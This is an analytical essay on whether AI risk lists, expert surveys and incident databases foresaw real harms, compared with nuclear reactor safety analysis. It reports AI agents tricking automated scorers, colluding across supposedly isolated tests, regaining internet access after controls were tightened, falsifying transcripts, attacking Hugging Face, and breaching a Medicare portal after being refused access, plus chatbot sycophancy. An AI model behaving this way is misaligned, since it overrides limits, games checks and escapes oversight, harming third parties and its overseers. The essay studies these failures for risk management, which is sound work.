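None of the 24 categories describes a crash in AI investment, which may be an omission. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon, warns that the boom has grown large enough to threaten the wider economy. Weldon expects the biggest cloud companies to invest around $800 billion in 2026. Losing an eighth of that would reach the survey's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

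A finance ministry that relied on the list would miss this risk, though the list's makers could reasonably leave it out because it is perhaps a risk from investors rather than from AI. One panel member mentioned a possible bubble in a comment on power centralization, but only as a reason the largest companies' share of the stock market might shrink again.

With little extra work, the researchers could have used the first round to ask each member to name one serious risk that was missing, then added the best suggestions to the second questionnaire. That way, even a suggestion from a single person would have reached people who could judge it.

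The one advantage of the fixed list was that it made the panel consider subjects most taxonomies ignore. Few of the repository's source documents covered multi-agent risks, yet 109 of the 272 experts said they knew about them, and many people could give examples once the list included the topic.

### Listed risks that the scale fits badly

A listed risk can still get a rating that means very little. The clearest case is AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed. None of the scale's ten kinds of harm applied to AI systems, so experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it, which many found difficult.

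The experts also interpreted the AI welfare risk in different ways. One thought it almost certainly amounted to nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might be many times worse than all factory farming. Another worried more about people making bad decisions because they wrongly believed that an AI had feelings. An average of answers to such different questions is hard to use. Saeri and colleagues sensibly left AI welfare out of their main severity chart and warn readers not to take its low rating as a judgement that it is unimportant.

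Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among the risks that worried the whole panel most, but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own expertise may seem more striking to them, or that the scale may not capture what they are worried about. The comments give some support to the second explanation. One expert described a slow loss of human judgement that is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. The scale has columns for deaths, money and privacy but none for loss of judgement, and five years may be too short for the damage to appear. A company that dealt only with the ten most severe risks would leave out overreliance.

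The list also mixes causes with outcomes. Slattery told Burnham that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Experts had to decide for themselves whether to count the harm under the cause, the outcome, or both. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to unsafe products and races between developers. Another rated lack of transparency low because other categories already covered its effects. Each approach is sensible, but mixing them makes the scores hard to compare. A better questionnaire would ask about outcomes first, then how much each cause contributes to them.

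### What the ratings add to official lists

The experts' ratings for power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment all stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. Yet none of these risks is among the four that the EU's Code of Practice always requires developers to assess, and none is a tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The short lists may still be right, because a developer can't fix most of these problems by changing its model. Saeri and colleagues think these problems call for competition policy and protections for workers. Somebody else therefore has to take responsibility for them, and the survey gives only a rough idea of who. "Governance actors" includes every government, regulator and standards body, which is far too broad to own an entry in a register. The people the panel held responsible are also not the ones it expected to suffer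 most, so they have less reason to act.

According to MIT Sloan, the team now plans to study public documents from influential AI developers and large companies to see whether their response to each risk is in proportion to the experts' concern. This could reveal widely listed risks that nobody is managing, although a published plan doesn't prove that a company is carrying it out.

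## AI incidents checked against the lists

The panel's ratings are forecasts for the years up to 2030, so nobody can score them yet. The categories are easier to check, because journalists and researchers have been recording harm from AI for years.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news, and its volunteer editors group those about the same event. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the incidents into the MIT repository's categories and rate their severity. The tool became the MIT AI Incident Tracker. In June 2026, MIT Sloan put the tracker's total at over 1,400 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now gives 1,600.

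*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) counted the incidents in each of the repository's seven domains as of 10 June 2026. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a different language model to sort the 869 incidents in the same database in January 2025.

| Domain | Incidents, June 2026 | Share, June 2026 | Share, January 2025 |
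|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 567 | 38% | 22% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% | 24% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% | 27% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% | 4% |

About 60% of the incidents added in between involved deliberate misuse, assuming the two models sorted incidents in the same way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

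The language model assigned all 1,498 incidents to one of the seven domains, but the totals don't show how many fitted badly. Rao and colleagues tested their own model on risks that MIT's researchers had sorted by hand, and it chose the same domain 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were risks that could reasonably go in either of two domains. If the tracker's model disagreed with people equally often, about 250 of its incidents would be in a domain that a person would not have chosen.

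But people also disagree with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On reports of injuries from automated vehicles, pairs of people averaged 0.56 and a language model paired with a person averaged 0.69, though there were only a few pairs of each kind. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on one page that its model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but on another that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study.

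### What goes unreported

Gaps in reporting probably distort the record of AI incidents more than misclassification does. Thompson notes in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* that most harm from AI goes unreported. A fake video of a politician, for example, is much more newsworthy than a gradual loss of skill among people who depend on AI.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* records only one incident that did more than negligible direct damage to the environment. Rao and colleagues found that socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of the risks in the MIT repository but 4% of the incidents. They think the researchers were right to anticipate such harms, because harms of this kind develop slowly and are hard to trace to one system.

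Companies also control what outsiders learn about events in their labs. In most years, at most a few percent of tracked incidents happened before deployment. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

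Definitions of an incident also exclude some events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges three databases into 1,901 incidents, but keeps only events in which harm occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that other definitions include harm that could have happened. Leaving out near misses is a loss for anyone maintaining a register, because near misses can reveal a risk without anyone being harmed.

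### An expert ranking compared with incidents

OWASP, a community of software security specialists, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help lead the project, checked expert rankings against recorded incidents in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks by importance. Lambros and Wilson sorted 6,639 incidents under the same 20 risks and ranked the risks by estimated frequency. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.20 and a 90% interval that included zero.

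Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because the overall result stayed the same when they used four newer language models and when they checked against hand-labelled incidents. But these checks mostly tested the ranking by incidents. If that ranking is reliable, misclassified incidents are a less likely explanation for the disagreement between the two rankings.

The experts could still be right, because a rare risk can deserve first place and about 95% of the incidents came from databases of software flaws, which record the flaws people found and reported rather than the damage they did. The official 2026 list gives the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight. Three risks, including the corruption of training data, are ranked by the vote alone because there was no usable estimate from the incidents.

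### A stricter test of foresight

All 1,498 incidents fit a category in the MIT repository, but this doesn't show foresight, because made-up incidents would fit just as well.

An entry can be accurate without being useful. Rao and colleagues examined the documentation that developers post with their models on Hugging Face, and found that the developer of one text-to-video model had listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". A fraud that used a fake video would match this entry, but a reader couldn't learn from it who might lose money or how to protect them. About 85% of the 64,116 documents with a risk section had nothing of substance in that section, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled.

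A stricter test would be whether a list published before the event named the source of the harm, what would happen, and the consequence. An entry would pass if a competent reader could work out from it what to check or change, even if it didn't predict the date or the company. The length of the list should count too, because a document with thousands of specific warnings will get some right by luck.

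Here is how three recent cases do on this test:

| Incident | Closest earlier warning | What the warning lacked | How people overlooked the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that flattered users or reinforced delusions and self-harm, 2025 | A report on AI assistants, April 2024 | Harm from a chatbot that keeps agreeing | Flattery: listed and not acted on. Delusion and self-harm: listed in the wrong form |
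| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, September 2024 | Agents working together, and damage to another company | Escape: listed and not acted on. Coordination: listed in the wrong form |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | OWASP's "excessive agency" entry, 2023 | An attack on a stranger's website during harmless research | Listed in the wrong form |

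### Chatbots that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it much more flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings partly caused the change in behaviour.

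Researchers had already described this hazard well. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in December 2022 that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one, so training on their preferences could produce flattery. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

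Sycophancy was a listed risk, but OpenAI did not act on it. The tests it used to decide on releases did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests and a trial with users had gone well. It could have addressed the gap fairly easily by adding a test for sycophancy.

Cases of delusion and self-harm are harder to judge. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Newspapers also reported on people who became convinced during long conversations with a chatbot that they had made great discoveries or that the chatbot was conscious.

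That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates don't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, because many people with these problems would have used it anyway.

The 2024 report on AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and others came close to anticipating the chatbot harms of 2025. It warned that people would confide in assistants about their mental health, and that a bad reply to someone in crisis could have grave consequences. But its example of a bad reply was false information, so a developer who read it would probably have worked on accuracy. The chatbots of 2025 seem to have done much of their harm by agreeing with what users already believed. To catch that, a developer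 has to test whether a model will still disagree with a user after hundreds of messages. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. The MIT repository's rules excluded the piece because it was an editorial about a single kind of risk. The repository's nearest heading is "overreliance and unsafe use", which the 272 experts ranked 20th for severity.

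### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the July 2026 break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

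About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier reported that they were trying to steal solutions. The difference affects what a register should recommend, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that is trying to find out how it will be scored.

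OpenAI had published a very similar warning almost two years earlier, in its September 2024 safety report on a model called o1. During a security test that a fault had made impossible, the model found a weakness in the test system and used it to get the answer. OpenAI considered this benign, but noted that the model had acquired extra access when it could not reach its goal in the intended way. The benign rating was fair for o1 but would not have been for the agents of 2026. The report named the source and the event, but not the consequence, an attack on another company. The controls were fairly obvious, since testers could check that each task was possible and make sure the test system had no way out.

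More recent warnings included dozens of incidents that METR had documented across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company had rebuilt the service with tighter access controls by 8 July, but agents regained internet access and set up a new message board that same day. METR reports that OpenAI also started experiments with tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. This is close enough to "listed and not acted on" to count, because although OpenAI had responded to the risk, it started the experiments before establishing that the new controls worked.

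The coordination had appeared on lists in a different form. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and others, made collusion one of its three main types of failure. An appendix to the EU's Code of Practice, published that July, lists "colluding" with other AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk. But the usual examples involve agents that people deploy alongside each other, such as pricing programs in the same market. A team that believed its test agents were isolated would have had little reason to think these entries applied. It needed an entry saying that agents in separate tests might find a way to communicate.

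The Hugging Face attack surprised even one of its investigators, a specialist, who called it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered, and METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained passages that the agents under test had falsified, although all the examples METR saw were small. Still, METR had unusually good access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had warned that public incident reports leave out agents' reasoning and activity logs, and the evidence for the likely motive came from those records.

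### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model on 18 June 2026 to look into public spending on medicine. In Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes, and gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

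Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent lacked the safeguards public models usually have. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, not individuals' medical data.

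OWASP has listed "excessive agency" since 2023. The entry covers applications that do damage because developers gave them too many tools, too much access or too much freedom, and the main remedy is to give them less. That works well for an assistant that can both read and delete a company's email, but less well in this incident, because a research agent needs internet access and the website it attacked belonged to somebody else.

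The EU Code's appendix comes closer to the source of the problem by listing "lawlessness", which it defines roughly as acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or for the legally protected interests of others. But it doesn't describe what a lawless agent might do or who would be harmed. A useful entry would have warned that an agent on a harmless research task might treat a website's refusal of access as an obstacle and attack the site. A developer could then have made agents stop when refused access, and had someone watch for attempts to get around the refusal.

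For Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, the hazard was much more familiar. According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the flaw let an outsider make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. A human intruder could have used it too. An ordinary register entry for unauthorised access would have pointed to the right control, finding and fixing the flaw.

A low severity rating would also have been correct for this breach, but the same behaviour on a server holding patients' records would need a much higher one.

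OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. The company emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia on 10 September. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the security researcher Ax Sharma says the main lesson is how long detection took. The attack on Hugging Face started about three weeks after the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had noticed the breach at once, it would have known before the July tests that one of its agents had broken into an outside server to finish a task.

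### How much three cases can prove

The lists covered all three risks at least in part, but that result is partly due to hindsight, because someone who knows how an incident happened can usually find a matching entry among thousands. Nobody reading the lists beforehand would have known which entries to take seriously.

The selection is also unfair to the lists, because it leaves out hazards that somebody dealt with in time. Studies of disasters like Challenger have the same problem. All three cases involve OpenAI, so they may be better evidence about one company's habits than about AI risk lists in general.

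Three cases are also too few to show that unlisted risks are rare. Even if they were a random sample, finding no unlisted risks among them would be compatible with as many as 63% of all serious incidents being unlisted, since at that rate all three would still be listed about 5% of the time (0.37³). The cases do show that an accurate published warning may not prevent the harm, even when the company that needs the warning wrote it.

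A fairer test would use the lists as they stood on a set date and draw later incidents at random, including near misses where possible. It would also include some invented incidents, without telling the people matching incidents to entries which ones were invented. If they found a match on a list for 80% of the real incidents and 70% of the invented ones, that list would deserve very little credit.

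### Two older lists

Older lists can be checked against a longer record of incidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues in June 2016, describes five ways an AI system could cause accidents and illustrates them with a cleaning robot.

| Problem | Example with the robot | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database |
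| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it | OpenAI's agents tried to trick the scorer in July 2026 |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner can't check everything it does | OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Few public cases with physical machines |
| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing where its software did not expect one |

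Four of the five problems have clearly occurred. Failures of safe exploration are less certain, perhaps because developers do much of their training in simulations, where mistakes do no damage.

Of the paper's five problems, reward hacking does best on the stricter test. The paper explained that an agent might tamper with whatever calculates its reward, and it suggested isolating the agent from that mechanism. It also proposed planting deliberate weaknesses as trip wires, which would set off an alarm and stop the agent if it tried to exploit one. The other four problems are closer to research topics than register entries, and many different accidents would fit them.

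DeepMind's taxonomy, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, followed in December 2021 and listed 21 risks. Some were already happening, including stereotyping, toxic language and worse performance in some languages. A shorter 2022 version separated observed risks from anticipated ones, and only the anticipated ones can count as foresight.

Several of the predicted harms soon occurred. The taxonomy listed the risk that a model might lead users to commit unethical or illegal acts. Later that month, a man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, and a court later heard that a chatbot had encouraged him. The taxonomy also listed material harm from false information in law and medicine. In 2023, a New York judge fined lawyers who had submitted court cases invented by ChatGPT.

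The forecast of cheaper disinformation was right that people would try to spread it, but less clearly right about the effects. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, none of which had gained much of an audience.

Other risks came true in a different form. The taxonomy's anticipated risks included language models helping people write code for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The taxonomy also included fraud, which has become one of the most common kinds of incident. But much of this fraud probably relies on fake faces and voices, which the taxonomy did not cover because it dealt only with text.

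It is still unclear how far some of the listed risks have led to actual harm. Researchers have shown that models can infer private facts from what people write online, but there are few documented cases of resulting harm. The entry on malicious code also mentioned weapons, and no well-documented mass-casualty attack has depended on a language model. Economists still disagree about how much AI has worsened inequality or the quality of jobs, and a database of separate incidents is unlikely to settle that.

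Rao and colleagues used a model to sort developers' risks into a later version of the taxonomy, which lacked the category for general failures of an AI system that the MIT team later added. The model put risks that did not fit elsewhere under "representation and toxicity", which grew to over 62% of the total as a result.

Neither list included competition between developers, agents that work together against the people testing them, or an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish an ordinary task. Both also omitted models that behave differently when they think someone is testing them, a behavior that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere demonstrated in 2024. *Concrete Problems* left out deliberate misuse because it was about accidents, and DeepMind's taxonomy left out fake images and voices because it was about language. A company that adopted both lists in 2021 would therefore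 have had no entry for criminals who clone someone's voice.

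## Agreeing on the hazards of systems that do not yet exist

The older AI lists have gaps partly because their authors were writing about systems that nobody had built. A company planning its next model has the same problem, because it must decide which dangers to prepare for before it knows what the model will be able to do. But the methods that hospitals and process plants use assume that somebody can already describe the system.

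### What the methods need from a design

HAZOP's guidewords, such as "more" and "less", make sense only if each part of a design has an intended operation, and a general-purpose model has no single intended operation. People use the same model to draft speeches, check contracts and write software, and the guidewords would mean something different in each job. Ziosi and colleagues add that a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and that other companies may retrain it for a different industry.

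FMEA needs parts or steps that can fail. A neural network consists of billions of numbers that training adjusts together. Engineers don't give each number a job, so nobody can go through them asking how each might fail. But before training begins, a developer can still use FMEA on what surrounds the model, such as the network connection, the alarm and the approval procedure.

A new model has no incident record, and its predecessors' incidents reflect only what those models could do. Ziosi and colleagues compare relying on past incidents to judging an investment by its past returns. Developers also cannot fully predict a new model's abilities. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's overall error in predicting text, but that some specific abilities remained hard to foresee. Hazards usually depend on specific abilities, such as finding flaws in software.

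Some methods need less detail, so analysts can use them before there is a design. In scenario analysis, they start with a possible future and ask what could go wrong in it. In the fishbone method, they start with a harm and repeatedly ask how it might occur. In aspect-oriented hazard analysis, they start with a property the system might have. However, all three methods rely more on the analysts' imagination.

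### Three kinds of ignorance

People planning for a system that has not been built may not know how likely a recognised hazard is, how a recognised harm could occur, or that a hazard exists at all. Expert panels can help most with estimating likelihoods and least with hazards that nobody has thought of.

Even likelihoods can be hard to agree on. Around 1970, American nuclear experts argued about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. General Electric put the chance below 1 in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). There was good reason to doubt General Electric's figure, because a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

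Experts can estimate probabilities well when they have relevant experience. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, cite horse racing, where the odds at the start of a race match the results remarkably well over the long run. They were more worried about estimates for events nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. The same worry applies to the worst AI hazards, with which experts have little or no experience.

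Sometimes people know that a harm could happen but not how. Until 1966, American regulators relied on containment buildings to keep radioactivity in after an accident. That year, experts reviewing plans for two large reactors realised that a melted core might have enough energy to break through the containment. A panel can find such a path if its members know different parts of the system and discuss them together. The Hugging Face break-in was also a familiar kind of harm that came about in an unfamiliar way.

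A panel can do very little about a hazard that nobody has conceived. Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s because they were neither flammable nor toxic, the dangers experts knew to look for. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. A panel in 1930 would almost certainly have agreed that CFCs were safe, and would not have listed ozone depletion under any voting rule. It could still have agreed to keep looking for problems or to limit CFC emissions.

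The boundary between an unknown path and an unknown hazard depends on how broadly people describe the harm. CFCs increase the risk of skin cancer, an already familiar disease, so even this case could count as a new path to a known harm.

### How the Reactor Safety Study listed accidents

Nuclear engineers have decades of experience listing accidents that have not happened. In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead what became the Reactor Safety Study. Commercial reactors were already running, but none had melted down, so the study's team had to work out possible accidents from the designs.

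General Electric had tried something similar in 1953. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that the company struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail. Its statisticians and engineers also knew too little about each other's fields.

Rasmussen's team of more than 50 people combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to its causes. Analysts multiply the probabilities of independent causes that must occur together. When any one cause is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough if the probabilities are small.

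Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. Both use the same power supply, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Cooling stops if both pumps fail or if the power does:

(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.0011

An analyst who forgot the power supply would get 0.0001, one eleventh of the correct figure. Measuring the pumps more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

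A full diagram of a real reactor could contain billions of routes from a first fault to an outcome, so the team had to choose the ones that seemed to matter. It studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. The 1974 draft estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. Experts had long assumed it was about 1 in a million, and Wellock reports that Rasmussen had expected to confirm that figure.

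### The 1978 review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis and colleagues supported the method but thought the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

In one calculation, the study estimated the chance of three neighbouring control rods failing together. The chance was 1 in a trillion if the rods failed independently, and 1 in a million if 1% of single failures also disabled the other two. The study multiplied these two figures and took the square root, giving 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher.

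The reviewers also concluded that no list of accidents can be complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts should instead try to show that whatever they left out adds little to the total risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found one by 1978, but some reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. They were also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added very little. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that disabled many of the plant's safety systems.

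The reviewers disagreed about how much the study might have missed. Some argued that if it had missed a common type of accident, there would already have been near misses, and that perhaps only Browns Ferry qualified as one. They concluded that unlisted accidents would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, another physicist, doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

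That limit was quite loose. The largest commercial reactors had run for a combined 300 years or so without a meltdown. If the true rate had been one meltdown every 100 reactor-years, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99³⁰⁰). The absence of meltdowns therefore could not rule out a rate 170 times the study's estimate. The near-miss argument was stronger, but only if people could recognise near misses.

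### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979, six months after the review, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening, cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. People outside the plant received no significant dose of radiation.

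The risk of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island had been listed but not acted on. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had made a similar mistake, but that reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors asked it to send operators clearer instructions, but these instructions had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

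*Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the study's probabilities. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 years in total by then. At the study's estimate of 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was 2.3%. That is low, but it is nearly 60 times the 0.04% chance implied by the one-in-a-million figure that experts had believed before anybody drew up the list.

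In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, and three cores melted. The Reactor Safety Study had identified the loss of all power as an important route to a meltdown. One of the two reactors it examined, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, was of the same general type as those at Fukushima. Even in the United States, the NRC did not issue a rule on such blackouts until 1988.

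A large tsunami was also a known possibility. The wave was about twice as high as the plant's design allowed for (Ebisawa, Sugino and colleagues, 2012, *Usability of Tsunami PRA Based on Accidents of Fukushima Dai-ichi NPP*). But in 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres there, higher than the one that came. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticises Japan's regulator for failing to review TEPCO's simulations. It adds that European plants had greatly improved their defences after a flood at a French plant in 1999, and that Japanese operators knew about this. TEPCO and the regulator had therefore rated a known risk too low and done too little about it.

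Robert Budnitz, one of the 1978 reviewers, told an NRC audience in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequence. That is reasonable if "loss of all power" counts as the entry for Fukushima, but not if the entry has to specify a tsunami. The broad entry could have been enough, because an owner who asked what would happen if every generator failed at once could have moved some of them to higher ground without predicting a tsunami.

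The estimated frequency has also held up fairly well. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years in total, and three accidents had melted a large part of at least one core. That is about one accident every 4,800 reactor-years, or three to four times the study's rate. One of the three was at Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the study did not examine. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry response to the 1978 review, had argued that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. The worldwide record suggests the results were too optimistic, though three accidents are too few to be sure.

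### How nuclear regulators allow for what they missed

The NRC now treats a calculated risk as one part of a decision. Under guidance it first issued in 1998, a plant owner justifying a change by its low risk must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and defence in depth. A safety margin is how much more a part can withstand than it is expected to. Defence in depth means having several barriers, so that an accident has to get past all of them. Both can help protect against a hazard that is missing from the risk analysis.

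Regulators distinguish between hazards that analysts knowingly left out and those nobody has identified. For a known omission, such as accidents during maintenance shutdowns, an analyst can estimate an upper limit on the risk or restrict the decision to cases the analysis covers. For unidentified hazards, regulators have to rely on margins, barriers and continued monitoring.

Since the late 1980s, the NRC has also used expert panels to rank physical phenomena. A panel takes one accident and one outcome, such as the highest temperature the fuel reaches, and lists everything that could affect that outcome. The experts then rate how much each phenomenon matters and how well anyone understands it. In 2008, the NRC published tables of these ratings for a planned gas-cooled reactor that has never been built.

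The second rating is useful because it stops ignorance from looking like low risk. A panel could do the same for an AI agent before training. In this invented example, the outcome is the agent reaching an outside computer during a test:

| Question about the agent | Importance | Knowledge | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it find flaws in the test network? | High | Medium | Test early versions during training |
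| Can separate copies find a way to communicate? | High | Low | Start research now |
| Will it use more computing power than planned? | Low | High | Nothing further |

On an ordinary risk register, the experts might give the question about copies a middling score because they were unsure. This method puts it at the top of the research list instead. But the method still can't rank a question that nobody asks, and AI researchers have no equivalent of the laws of heat and fluid flow to help them work out which questions matter.

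### Where reactors are a poor guide to AI

The most feared reactor accidents involve the core melting, so analysts can work backwards from that event to its possible causes. AI risks have no such common event. Rasmussen's team could also use failure rates for pumps and valves from other industries. No comparable figures exist for how often an AI agent ignores an instruction, and a figure for one model might not apply to the next.

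Unlike a pump, an AI agent can look for a way around a safeguard. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on the same day the company finished tightening its controls. The chance that a control fails therefore depends on what the agent tries as well as on how well engineers built the control. Fault trees are badly suited to estimating that chance, and Rasmussen's team left out sabotage because it had no good way to estimate the probability.

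Copies of a model are also likely to have the same flaws, so using some agents to check others that run on the same model provides much less protection than people would expect from the number of agents.

Nuclear regulators can also set limits on risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which don't account for how likely anyone is to be harmed. AI also moves much faster. The NRC took 13 years after the final study to issue its blackout rule, while AI companies now replace their models within months.

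AI developers have one advantage over nuclear engineers in that they can run a model millions of times before releasing it, whereas engineers cannot repeatedly melt down reactors to study the results.

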